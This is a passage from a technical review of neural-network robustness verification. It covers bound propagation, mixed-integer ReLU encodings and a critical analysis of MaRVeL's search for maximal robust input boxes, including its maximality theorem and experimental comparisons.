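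*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a new implementation of α-CROWN. Luna adds the comparison between scores to the network as a final layer and bounds their difference directly, which avoids the precision lost by bounding each score separately. It also tunes the slopes that determine the ranges of the hidden units. Because an adjustment that helps the output can loosen some of these ranges, Luna keeps the tightest ranges found so far.

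With 20 rounds of tuning on a graphics processor, Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA, the program behind α,β-CROWN, on all 11 benchmarks, usually two to three times faster, and its bounds were about equally tight. Tuning is still slow for larger networks. One set of bounds for a CIFAR-100 image classifier took 13 seconds on average, and a gradient search would need new bounds after every step. The search could save time by updating the slopes and the box together, since the limit is differentiable in both.

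*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes another improvement, called clipping, which reuses the linear bound to shrink the region that still needs a proof. In the two-neuron network, parallel lines over the whole domain give a lower bound of 1 − x/2 on the margin. This is positive for every x below 2, so only the box [2, 4] still needs a proof. Both ReLUs are active there, so the margin is exactly 1, and the proof is complete without splitting the domain into cases.

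In a larger network, clipping also tightens the ranges of the hidden units. Verifiers that split the problem into cases usually calculate these ranges only once because recalculating them for every case takes too long. For one network, a full recalculation could take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds to update the ranges after clipping.

On a benchmark of neural-network controllers, the most thorough form of clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer. On another benchmark, it halved the number of cases but increased the time by 80%. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, clipping raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust from 60.5% to 65.5%, with an upper limit of 84%.

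Even with the best slopes, relaxing each ReLU separately can leave the bound loose. For example, ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) has a maximum of 2 when both features are between −1 and 1. The upper lines are (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2 and (x_1 − x_2 + 2)/2, which add up to x_1 + 2, so the relaxation allows values up to 3. Tuning α doesn't help because it only changes the lower lines.

A verifier can avoid this by bounding the sum of the two ReLUs directly. It checks the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, finds that the sum is at most 2 in each, and adds this bound as a constraint. Doing so for every group of ReLUs would take too long. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore selects only two or three ReLUs at a time, choosing those whose relaxation seems to cause the most error.

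They added this method to the first round of bounds in Marabou, a verifier that then splits the problem into cases. With a limit of almost four hours per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 when it relaxed each ReLU separately. A version that applied joint bounds throughout the network solved only 94, because computing them took too much of the time.

The current version of α,β-CROWN combines several of these ideas. According to Ladner and colleagues, it tunes the bounds of hidden and final layers together and tightens them with further constraints. Liu and colleagues designed their search to work with any bounds that are differentiable with respect to the box, so newer linear bounds could replace the old ones and should give larger boxes.

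With exact bounds on the smallest margin, an asymmetric search that reached a local optimum would end at a maximal box, up to the tolerance δ, because moving any of the box's bounds outward increases its volume. Only a complete verifier can provide exact results for every box, but it normally returns a verdict or a counterexample, and neither is enough to determine how to adjust the box's 1,568 bounds. MaRVeL, the program that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later compared with these searches, combines gradient steps with an exact solver.

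## Gradient search guided by an exact solver

MaRVeL moves all the bounds of a box at once, like the searches in the previous section, but it checks each box with a mixed-integer solver that can calculate the margin exactly. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen presented it in January 2023 at VMCAI, a conference on program verification. The search looks for the box that contains the input and maximises

size of the box + λ × margin of the box.

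The size is a norm of the widths, in practice the total width, and λ is a positive weight on the margin. Robustness is part of the objective rather than a requirement, so the search can propose a box that is not robust. The result is still sound because the solver checks every proposed box and the program returns the last one that passed.

### Encoding a ReLU exactly

MaRVeL describes the network to the solver with an encoding that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Suppose that a ReLU receives z and returns y, and that z lies between l and u inside the box. If the ReLU is undecided, the encoding adds a variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

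- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that a ReLU can produce, and a indicates whether the ReLU is active. A ReLU that is always active or always inactive in the box doesn't need the variable a.

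Everything else in the network is linear, so for each other class, the solver can minimise the score of the given input's class minus the score of that other class. The smallest of these minima is the margin of the box, and a point that attains it is a weakest point.

Only one ReLU can be undecided in the two-neuron network of the previous section. Its variable a splits the domain at x = 0, as the exact analysis did, so the solver can prove the whole domain robust.

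This precision takes a lot of computation because the solver may have to consider many combinations of zeros and ones. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the problem would be a linear program and much easier to solve. But Liao, Genest and colleagues show in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) that the constraints would then allow every point of a triangle around the ReLU's graph. For a given z, y is largest when the third and fourth constraints give the same limit, at a = (z − l) / (u − l). That limit is u × (z − l) / (u − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation.

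The encoding can work on large networks if few ReLUs are undecided. Tjeng and colleagues verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which only 1,906 on average could be undecided in the small uniform balls they tested. Other researchers had trained this network to be easy to verify.

The ranges l to u matter just as much. On a digit classifier, the solver took 0.08 seconds on average with ranges calculated for the ball under test, but 56 seconds with ranges for all valid images. A search for a large box is likely to slow down in the same way, because the ranges widen as the box grows.

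### From a weakest point to a direction

A mixed-integer solver returns only a number and a point, whereas linear bounds give a formula that can be differentiated. MaRVeL therefore gets its direction by computing the gradient of the network's margin at that point, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Here g_i is the rate at which the margin changes as feature i of this weakest point increases.

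To see why this helps, suppose the box has a single weakest point, which lies on the upper side of the box in feature i. Moving that side outward by a small distance t lets the weakest point move with it, so the box's margin changes by about g_i × t. Moving a side the weakest point doesn't touch has no immediate effect on the margin. The exact slope is therefore g_i for the sides the weakest point touches and 0 for the others.

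MaRVeL uses a simpler rule, which assigns the slope g_i to both bounds of feature i. The total width has a slope of 1 for each upper bound and −1 for each lower bound. Up to a common factor, one step therefore changes

u_i by 1 + λg_i, and l_i by −1 + λg_i.

The difference between these changes is 2, whatever g_i is. The margin term therefore shifts the box away from the weakest point without changing its widths, while the size term widens the box equally in every feature. The widths start to differ only because some bounds reach the edge of the domain, the program stops them, or the box would otherwise move off the input.

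The weight λ adjusts at every step:

λ = λ_0 × (length of the size gradient) / (length of the margin gradient).

In the experiments, λ_0 starts at 0.99, which gives the two terms almost equal strength. For the total width, the formula reduces to λ_0 divided by the root mean square of the g_i. On the side where a feature approaches the decision boundary, its bound therefore moves outward only if the feature's sensitivity is less than the root mean square divided by λ_0. The bounds of more sensitive features can move outward on that side only after λ_0 falls.

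Take the boundary 10x_1 + x_2 = 1 from earlier, with the input (0, 0). The gradient of the margin is (−10, −1) everywhere, so λ is about 0.139 and the first step has these proportions:

| Bound | Size term | Margin term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of x_1 | −1 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Upper bound of x_1 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.39 |
| Lower bound of x_2 | −1 | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| Upper bound of x_2 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.86 |

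The upper bound of x_1 would move inward, but it stays at 0 because the box has to contain the input. The other three bounds move outward. If λ_0 stays above about 0.71 until they have finished moving, the search ends close to the optimal box, [−1, 0] × [−1, 1]. Expanding one bound at a time, starting with x_1, could instead end at the box of total width 2.1.

When the boundary is x_1 + x_2 = 1, both upper bounds move at the same speed, so the search ends near the square [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5]. This square has the largest area, and a single pass over the bounds cannot reach it.

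### One iteration

The search starts from the box that contains only the input. Each iteration then goes through these steps:

1. **Discard classes.** DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on linear relaxation, calculates a lower limit on the margin against each other class. If the limit is positive, that class cannot win anywhere in the box, and MaRVeL ignores it for this iteration. If this would leave no class at all, MaRVeL keeps the one with the smallest limit, because it still needs a weakest point.
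2. **Solve.** The mixed-integer solver finds the smallest margin and the weakest points for each remaining class. MaRVeL runs these problems in parallel.
3. **Accept or reject.** If all the margins are positive, the box is robust and MaRVeL stores it. Otherwise, MaRVeL returns to the last robust box and freezes some of its bounds, which means that they can no longer move.
4. **Adjust the weight.** If the box was not robust or had hardly grown, MaRVeL multiplies λ_0 by a constant below 1. This gives the size more influence in later steps.
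5. **Combine the gradients.** MaRVeL averages the gradients at the weakest points, with weights proportional to e^(−margin).
6. **Move the bounds.** The box takes a small step of fixed length in the combined direction. MaRVeL then moves any bound that has passed the input back to it and restores the frozen bounds.

The average in the fifth step covers several classes because more than one decision boundary may be nearby. If the search followed only the gradient at the lowest margin, it could move away from one boundary and into another. With margins of 0.1 and 2, the weights are 0.87 and 0.13, so the closer boundary has more influence on the average.

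The margin term doesn't get stronger as the box approaches a boundary, because the formula for λ cancels the length of the margin gradient. It also cannot help much when the box has boundaries on opposite sides, since shifting the box away from one brings it closer to the other. The search must therefore handle candidates that are not robust.

The search ends when every bound is frozen or when λ_0 falls below a preset minimum. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen argue that one of these must eventually happen, because each rejected box freezes or tightens at least one bound, and λ_0 keeps falling if the accepted boxes stop growing.

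### Freezing bounds after a failed step

If the search only returned to the last robust box after a failure, its next step would go in much the same direction and fail again. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried a version that continued after a failure without freezing anything. It always reached its one-hour limit, and its boxes were about the same size as those of a version that stopped at the first failure.

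MaRVeL instead uses the adversarial examples among the weakest points of the failed box, an idea known as counterexample-guided synthesis. Each of these examples lies inside the failed box but outside the last robust box, so it lies beyond at least one of the robust box's bounds. Freezing any one of those bounds keeps the example out of every later box.

Suppose one adversarial example lies beyond the upper bounds of features 1 and 2, and another lies beyond the upper bound of feature 2 and the lower bound of feature 3. Freezing the upper bound of feature 2 excludes both. A smallest set of bounds that excludes all the examples is called a minimal hitting set, and freezing only this set leaves the most bounds free to move in later steps. The implementation instead freezes every bound that any example lies beyond (the union), which in this case is all three.

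The union can stop bounds that still have plenty of room. Suppose that both features run from −1 to 1, that the input is (0, 0), and that the class changes only where x_1 and x_2 are both above 0.5. If the last robust box has both upper bounds at 0.495 and the next candidate moves them to 0.505, the solver returns (0.505, 0.505). These are the possible outcomes once the lower bounds have reached −1:

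| Bounds frozen | Final box | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of x_2 only | [−1, 1] × [−1, 0.495] | 2.99 |
| Both upper bounds | [−1, 0.495] × [−1, 0.495] | 2.24 |

The first box is maximal up to the step size. In the second, either upper bound could move to 1 if the other stayed fixed.

MaRVeL uses the union for speed. Adversarial examples usually occur in clusters, so excluding one leaves its neighbours to cause the next failure. With less restrictive rules, including the minimal hitting set, the search spent many iterations removing these neighbours without changing its last robust box. After one hour, the average diameter under these rules was at most 80% of that achieved with the union. For the same reason, MaRVeL freezes a bound at its last robust position rather than just short of the adversarial example.

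In practice, the rule that does not guarantee a maximal box found larger boxes. But this result depends on the time limit, and a slower rule could find larger boxes than the union if it had longer to run.

### A run with two features

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the algorithm on the small network mentioned earlier, whose two features run from −1 to 1. It has ten classes, and the input (0.075, 0.93) belongs to class 7. The main stages of the search are:

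| Step | Box or adversarial example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input alone | DeepPoly leaves only class 8 to check |
| 25 | Box [0.075, 0.32] × [0.75, 1] | The upper bound of x_2 reaches the edge of the domain and freezes |
| 55 | Box [0.075, 0.61] × [0.65, 1] | The box is close to class 8 at (0.075, 0.66) |
| 86 | Weakest points (0.065, 0.65) and (0.87, 0.64) | The box is also close to class 6, on its right |
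| 89 | Adversarial example (0.88, 0.649) | The upper bound of x_1 freezes at 0.878 and the lower bound of x_2 at 0.649 |
| 90 | Adversarial example (0.055, 0.649) | The lower bound of x_1 freezes at 0.065 |

At the first step, the solver solves one problem instead of nine, because DeepPoly rules out the other eight classes. By step 25, the box has moved mainly to the right and downward, but its two widths are almost equal, at 0.245 and 0.25. We would expect this if the margin term shifts the box and the size term widens it.

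Class 8 lies to the left of the box and below it. By step 55, the gradient at the weakest point pushes the box to the right and upward. The upper bound of x_2 is already at the edge, so most of the later growth is to the right, where the box meets class 6. The margin term can no longer move the box away from both classes at once, and the search soon fails for the first time.

The example at step 89 lies slightly beyond two bounds of the last robust box, so the union freezes both bounds. The next failure freezes the remaining free bound, and the search returns [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1]. The optimal box's average diameter is about 7% larger.

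The last step also shows that the box is maximal only to within about 0.01 at the lower bound of x_1. That bound passed the check at 0.065 and failed at 0.055, so its true limit lies between those values.

For two features, this search is less efficient than a binary search for each bound, which would reach the same precision in about 25 yes-or-no queries instead of 90 iterations. Gradient steps have the advantage when there are many features. Running a binary search on every bound of a 784-pixel image can take more than 12,000 queries, whereas each step of MaRVeL can move all 1,568 bounds.

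### The maximality theorem

The theorem states that MaRVeL's final box is maximal under four conditions:

1. After each failure, MaRVeL freezes a minimal hitting set.
2. The steps are small.
3. The mixed-integer verifier is precise.
4. The search ends because every bound is frozen.

Moving any bound outward adds an adversarial example to the box, unless the bound is already at the edge of the domain.

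In the proof sketch, the objective at first contains only the size of the box. Each step then moves every bound outward unless the bound is at the edge of the domain or MaRVeL has frozen it to exclude an adversarial example. The verifier is precise, so the example is real, and the steps are small, so the frozen bound is close to it. The hitting set is minimal, so MaRVeL freezes no bound unnecessarily. According to the sketch, the same reasoning holds when the margin term is added, because λ_0 keeps falling until the size term moves every bound that can still move.

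The theorem doesn't specify how small the steps must be. Their size matters because a frozen bound can stop up to one step short of its limit. Large steps don't risk jumping over an adversarial region, because the verifier checks the whole box. Since no box with a strictly positive margin is exactly maximal unless it fills the domain, we can only read the conclusion as "maximal up to the step size".

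Small steps don't close another gap in the argument, however. A hitting set that is minimal after one failure may contain a bound that a later failure makes unnecessary. Suppose that the classifier ignores x_2 and changes class where x_1 exceeds 0.5. The input is again (0, 0), and the objective is the size alone, as in the first part of the proof. The upper bounds then grow together, and the search can go wrong as follows:

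1. The last robust box has both upper bounds at 0.495, and the next candidate moves both to 0.505.
2. The solver returns the adversarial example (0.505, 0.505), which lies beyond both upper bounds. Freezing either one excludes it, so each is a minimal hitting set on its own.
3. MaRVeL freezes the upper bound of x_2 at 0.495.
4. The next candidate fails at (0.505, 0.495). This point lies only beyond the upper bound of x_1, so MaRVeL freezes that bound too.

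The upper bound of x_2 is now stuck at 0.495, although it could move to 1. Smaller steps only bring both bounds closer to 0.5. The problem would not arise if the solver returned all the weakest points, because one of them is (0.505, 0), which only the upper bound of x_1 can exclude. But there are infinitely many weakest points here, and a solver returns only some of them.

The margin term makes this mistake unlikely. The margin doesn't depend on x_2, so the range of x_2 can expand to the edges of the domain while the term holds back the upper bound of x_1. But the term can also move bounds inward, which causes a different problem. When we expand one bound at a time, an adversarial example that stops a bound keeps blocking it, because the other ranges never shrink. In MaRVeL, another range can shrink after a bound freezes and leave the example outside the box. The frozen bound could then have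 room to move, but MaRVeL never releases it.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give a weaker guarantee for the union. They argue that each update freezes at least one bound that is at its limit, so k updates with no bounds in common give at least k such bounds. The earlier example, where the class changes only if both features exceed 0.5, contradicts this, because one update freezes both upper bounds although neither is at its limit. An adversarial example that lies beyond two bounds shows that they cannot both move, but it does not show whether either could move alone.

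### What the experiments relax

The main experiments depart from three of the four conditions in ways that we can check:

| Condition | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Minimal hitting set | MaRVeL freezes the union |
| Precise verifier | At most 200 exactly encoded ReLUs per layer, and 100 seconds for the solver |
| Every bound frozen at the end | One hour for each input |

**Partial encoding.** If a layer has more than 200 undecided ReLUs, MaRVeL exactly encodes those with the widest ranges and replaces the others with DeepPoly's linear bounds. The convolutional networks and the fully connected networks with 250 or 400 units per layer can exceed this limit, but the fully connected networks with 50 or 100 units per layer cannot.

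This makes the verifier incomplete. A positive margin still proves that the box is robust, but a negative one may result from the relaxation alone. MaRVeL has to reject a box with a negative margin whatever the cause, so the search can stop before it reaches the decision boundary.

However, a full encoding might not do better within a realistic time. Liao and colleagues tested one on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, allowing up to 10,000 seconds per image. It proved 40% of the images robust, while attacks had shown only that at most 90% were. On one image for a larger network, partial encodings gave tighter bounds than a full encoding at every time limit tested, and produced them more than ten times as fast.

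The choice of which ReLUs to encode exactly has a large effect on precision. In the same network, their method needed four exactly encoded ReLUs to match the precision that an older rule reached with 24. The older rule multiplies the width of a ReLU's range by the size of its outgoing weight. MaRVeL's rule considers only the width, so choosing ReLUs better could make its verifier more precise without adding binary variables.

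While it runs, a mixed-integer solver tracks the lowest margin it has found so far at any point in the box and a proven lower bound on the margin. The two are equal when it finishes. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the lower bound is valid even if the solver reaches its time limit and stops early. If the bound is already positive, the box is robust.

By contrast, a positive margin at the best point found so far does not prove that the box is robust, because the solver may not have reached the weakest point. To stay sound, MaRVeL must therefore base its verdict on the proved limit. It can still take the gradient at the best point found, but that gradient may move the box away from the wrong part of the boundary.

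**The total time limit.** If the solver used its full 100 seconds in every iteration, an hour would allow only about 36 iterations, even with all the classes checked in parallel, and the two-feature run needed 90 iterations. When time runs out, the last robust box is still valid, but some of its bounds may never have met an obstacle. A run that ends because λ_0 has become too small doesn't meet the fourth condition either.

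If the solver's arithmetic is correct, none of these shortcuts can make a non-robust box pass the check. However, the rounding errors discussed earlier could affect MaRVeL's proofs. MaRVeL is a module of ERAN, a verification program from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. According to its documentation, ERAN accounts for floating-point rounding except in the linear and mixed-integer solver behind the analysis that MaRVeL uses.

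Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, show that verifiers easily make mistakes when a region is close to the largest robust size. They used a mixed-integer program to calculate the largest robust uniform ball, then asked verifiers to check a ball 0.999 times as large. Several wrongly reported that it was not robust, which the paper attributes mainly to numerical tolerances. In a search for a large box, this kind of error freezes a bound too early and only makes the final box somewhat smaller. False proofs of robustness are more serious, and a separate test with balls that were too large revealed a bug that made one popular verifier give them. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

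MaRVeL doesn't guarantee that its box is maximal. One pass over the bounds, starting from that box, could provide this guarantee if the verifier answered every query. But testing both bounds of each pixel in a 784-pixel image once could take 1,568 queries, or almost 44 hours at 100 seconds each.

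## How the methods' boxes compare in size

In a 2023 paper, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured every box by its average diameter and found that MaRVeL's boxes were much larger than those of the earlier gradient searches. MaRVeL's boxes may still not be maximal. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer verifiers.

For the symmetric boxes, they ran the code that Liu and colleagues had released. They then extended it to asymmetric boxes to reproduce Amoeba, the method of Li and colleagues. Both versions use CROWN, a verifier based on linear relaxation. The asymmetric results therefore come from a reconstruction of Amoeba, whose published formulas use interval arithmetic instead.

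### Two features, with a known optimum

The first test uses a task that Liu and colleagues designed. They placed ten random points in a square, with both features between −1 and 1, and gave each point its own class. Every other point has the class of the nearest of the ten, so the classes form polygons. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trained a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs on 9,000 points, and it classified over 99% of 1,000 test points correctly. Because the task has only two features, a grid search could find the optimal box for each input.

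Over 100 inputs, the average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimum. The two earlier methods reached at most 26%. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for the earlier methods.

The 93% is a ratio of two averages, each taken over both features and all the inputs, so a particular box may fall well short of it. For example, if the optimal boxes for two inputs have average diameters of 1.5 and 0.1, and a search finds boxes of 1.44 and 0.05, the ratio of the averages is 93%, but the second box has only half the optimal diameter. Averaging over features can also hide a very thin box. A box with widths of 1.8 and 0.06 has 93% of the average diameter of an optimal box with widths of 1 and 1.

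### Images and malware

The other tests cover three sets of images and a set of PDF files, some of them malicious. Each PDF file has 135 features. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs with 3,072 features. The table gives the average diameter over 50 inputs per network, with a limit of one hour per input. A label such as 3×50 means a fully connected network with layers of 50 units, and "Conv" means a convolutional network. The last two columns show the largest uniform balls that MaRVeL's mixed-integer verifier and CROWN could prove robust.

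| Network | MaRVeL | Asymmetric (Li) | Symmetric (Liu) | Uniform, mixed-integer | Uniform, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 3×50 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| PDF files, 3×100 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, 3×50 | 0.196 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 3×100 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3×50 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.0295 | 0.066 | 0.024 |
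| Fashion-MNIST, 3×250 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, 3×400 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, Conv2 | 0.041 | – | – | 0.007 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, Conv2 | 0.063 | – | – | 0.016 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, Conv3 | 0.011 | – | – | 0.009 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Conv2 | 0.008 | – | – | 0.003 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Conv3 | 0.005 | – | – | 0.003 | – |

On the fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.0 times as wide as the asymmetric boxes and 5.2 times as wide as the symmetric ones. The paper's headline figure of 5.1 combines the two. The ratio for the asymmetric boxes ranged from 2.5 on the larger Fashion-MNIST network to 7.3 on the smaller MNIST network. The paper has no such comparison for the convolutional networks because the code from Liu and colleagues doesn't support them, although Amoeba does.

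MaRVeL's boxes were 2.6 times as wide as the uniform balls from its own verifier, on average over all twelve networks. On Fashion-MNIST Conv3, the gap was small, with averages of 0.011 for the boxes and 0.009 for the balls. The paper reports averages without their spread, so we can't tell how consistent this difference is across the 50 inputs.

The gain over uniform balls was smaller for larger networks. This held in all five pairs in the table where both networks were of the same type and trained on the same data. On MNIST, for example, the ratio fell from 2.7 for the 3×50 network to 1.5 for the 3×100 network. MaRVeL may have frozen the bounds earlier on the larger networks, or the weight on the margin may have reached its minimum sooner. The one-hour limit doesn't seem to be the main reason, because runs on the larger network of each pair ended sooner on average.

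Allowing different widths to the left and right added little to the boxes' size in this comparison. The asymmetric boxes were at most 14% wider than the symmetric ones, and on one network they were slightly narrower. Li and colleagues found a 33% gain on one of their Fashion-MNIST networks. The two papers use different networks, bounds and measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Nobody knows the optimal boxes for any of these twelve networks, so only the two-feature test shows how close MaRVeL gets to the optimum. That test was easy because the network had just 20 ReLUs, so the solver could encode all of it exactly. The average run was far shorter than the time limit. On the larger image classifiers, MaRVeL may have to approximate some of the ReLUs, and many runs last most of the one-hour limit, with an average of 51.9 minutes on MNIST Conv2.

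### How much the verifier contributes

MaRVeL differs from the earlier methods in its verifier, its objective and its search, so the factor of 5.1 doesn't measure the benefit of any one of them. Comparing the two columns of uniform balls isolates the effect of the verifier, because finding the largest uniform ball takes only a binary search. The mixed-integer verifier's uniform balls were twice as wide as CROWN's in the two-feature test, and 3.3 times as wide on average on the seven fully connected networks.

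We can then compare how much each search gained over the uniform ball of its own verifier:

| Network | Verifier: mixed-integer ball ÷ CROWN ball | MaRVeL box ÷ mixed-integer ball | Asymmetric box ÷ CROWN ball | MaRVeL box ÷ asymmetric box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 3×50 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| PDF files, 3×100 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 3×50 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| MNIST, 3×100 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
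| Fashion-MNIST, 3×50 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3×250 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3×400 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.7 |

On the smaller MNIST network, for example, changing the verifier made the uniform ball 3.0 times as wide. MaRVeL's box was 2.7 times as wide as its ball, while the asymmetric search's box was only 1.1 times as wide as CROWN's ball. MaRVeL's box was therefore about 3.0 × 2.7 / 1.1, or roughly 7, times as wide as the asymmetric search's.

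The verifier contributed more than all the other differences combined on six of the seven networks, the exception being the smaller one for PDF files. On the Fashion-MNIST 3×250 and CIFAR-10 networks, the asymmetric search gained more over its own ball than MaRVeL did, so the verifier could account for the whole advantage there. The CIFAR-10 ratios are imprecise because the paper rounds CROWN's ball to 0.002, and the verifier's factor on that network could be anywhere from about 6 to 10. Without CIFAR-10, the verifier's average factor falls from 3.3 to about 2.7.

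This calculation probably understates the verifier's contribution. Linear bounds become looser as a box grows, so an exact verifier should help more with large boxes than with the small uniform balls used here.

One of MaRVeL's tests gives more direct evidence. On the smaller MNIST network, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen varied the number of exactly encoded ReLUs per layer from 10 to 50 (the full width of a layer) without changing the search. As the number rose, the boxes grew and the runs took longer.

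### The objective and the frozen bounds

Scoring boxes by average diameter also favours MaRVeL, because MaRVeL maximises total width, which ranks boxes in the same order. The earlier methods maximise volume, so they may accept a smaller total width to avoid very narrow intervals.

Two searches can return boxes of very different sizes because they maximize different quantities. Suppose one maximizes volume and the other maximizes total width. Both use symmetric boxes and an exact verifier, and the edges of the domain are far away. The margin at the input is 1 and falls by 1 for each unit of the first feature and by 10 for each unit of the second. The box with the largest volume has half-widths of 0.5 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. The box with the largest total width has half-widths of 1 and 0, so its average diameter is about 1.8 times as large, but its volume is zero.

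Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen don't report volume, the measure used for the earlier methods, so we can't tell whether MaRVeL would lead on it, or by how much.

Freezing bounds after a failed step also accounts for part of MaRVeL's gain. The authors compared the full program with a version that stops at the first box that is not robust, and the full program's boxes were 1.8 times as wide on average over all twelve networks. Two networks raise this average considerably. Freezing increased the average diameter from 0.010 to 0.041 on MNIST Conv2 and from 0.015 to 0.047 on the CIFAR-10 3×400 network. The gain was less than 40% on seven of the twelve networks.

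The full program also ran for longer, but the extra time alone doesn't explain its larger boxes, because continuing after failures without freezing any bounds barely increased box size.

On Fashion-MNIST Conv3, the version that stopped early found boxes with an average diameter of 0.008, slightly less than the 0.009 of the uniform balls. The search may have failed, since it could have returned the uniform ball, but the difference could also come from how the widths are counted. MaRVeL keeps its boxes inside the valid pixel range, whereas a uniform ball around a black pixel extends below the lowest valid value. The paper doesn't specify whether a ball's diameter includes this part. If it does, the figures for uniform balls are too high, and MaRVeL's advantage over them is larger than 2.6.

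### What the larger boxes cost

On the fully connected networks, MaRVeL took 19.9 times as long as the earlier methods, and the version that stops at the first failure took 6.5 times as long. The shorter version's boxes were still 3.7 times as wide as the asymmetric ones and 3.8 times as wide as the symmetric ones, so it achieved most of the increase in size in about a third of the full program's time. Over all twelve networks, the full program averaged 34 minutes per input and the shorter version averaged 8 minutes.

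The figure of 19.9 does not show how much the slowdown varies between networks. On the smaller network for PDF files, MaRVeL took 41.8 minutes, about 300 times as long as the asymmetric search, which took 0.14 minutes. On CIFAR-10, it took only about 7 times as long. The paper divides one average time by another, which gives the most weight to the networks where the earlier methods were slow. Calculating a ratio for each network and averaging the ratios, as the paper does for box sizes, gives a slowdown of about 77 times compared with the asymmetric search and 94 times compared with the symmetric one.

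The times also depend on the implementation and the hardware. Li and colleagues reported 1.5 to 2.8 seconds per image for Amoeba on fully connected MNIST networks. The reconstruction took 31 seconds on one MNIST network and more than four minutes on the other. CROWN's bounds take more computation than interval arithmetic, which probably explains some of the difference.

Verifiers have become faster since 2023, so an exact search may now take less time. For example, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes BaVerLy, a complete verifier that groups uniform balls for which the network performs similar computations and analyses each group together. Grouping them made verification 2.3 times as fast on average and reduced the average time for a set of balls from 13 hours to 5.

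Verifiers that split a problem into cases usually fix the state of one ReLU at a time and calculate new bounds after each split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fix several ReLUs at once and then search for the point at which the proof first succeeds. This works because the bounds nearly always improve with each split. Over 500 problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

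A search like MaRVeL's might not benefit as much from either method. It needs the weakest point of every box, including the robust ones, while these verifiers mainly have to decide whether a box is robust. BaVerLy also analyses similar balls in groups, but MaRVeL's next box depends on the result for the current one, so MaRVeL would have to process several inputs in parallel to form a group.

### Which pixels get the widest intervals

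The boxes also differ in shape. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the width of each pixel's interval over 50 images of different classes and drew the result as a heatmap. They did this for one MNIST and one Fashion-MNIST network, each trained both normally and adversarially.

MaRVeL's intervals were wider than those of the earlier methods for every pixel. The earlier methods gave the widest intervals to the background, which fits the idea that a classifier relies mainly on the object. MaRVeL gave some of the widest intervals to pixels of the object. All three methods produced wider intervals after adversarial training, but MaRVeL's heatmaps separated the object from the background more clearly.

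Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen conclude that their boxes give a better picture of the network's robustness, but the limits of the pixel range may explain part of the difference between the two methods' heatmaps. A black background pixel can only become brighter, so MaRVeL can extend its interval in only one direction, while a grey pixel of the object can become brighter or darker. The formulation of Liu and colleagues doesn't enforce these limits, so it also counts the invalid half of a black pixel's interval. The background intervals would then look wider in their heatmaps and narrower in MaRVeL's even if the network were equally robust to brightening background and object pixels.

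The objective also matters, because a search that maximizes total width can widen one pixel's interval while narrowing several others. A heatmap of the same network could therefore change even if only the objective changed.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Finding out which search is better would require running both with the same verifier. The earlier searches could run with tighter linear bounds, and MaRVeL could run with CROWN alone. The mixed-integer verifier could also expand the earlier methods' final boxes, which would show how much further those boxes could have grown. The verifier's settings also matter, because boxes near the decision boundary are the hardest to prove robust. Troxell and colleagues control this difficulty in their tests by adjusting the gap between the box and a known boundary point.

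Both methods also have to search the same **family of boxes**. A search limited to symmetric boxes cannot return an asymmetric one, and either both searches or neither should respect the limits of the domain. Comparing boxes with other shapes is harder still. For a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* compares boxes with regions of less restricted shape around the same patients. The boxes and the other regions overlapped, but neither contained the other, so a ranking would depend on how we measure size.

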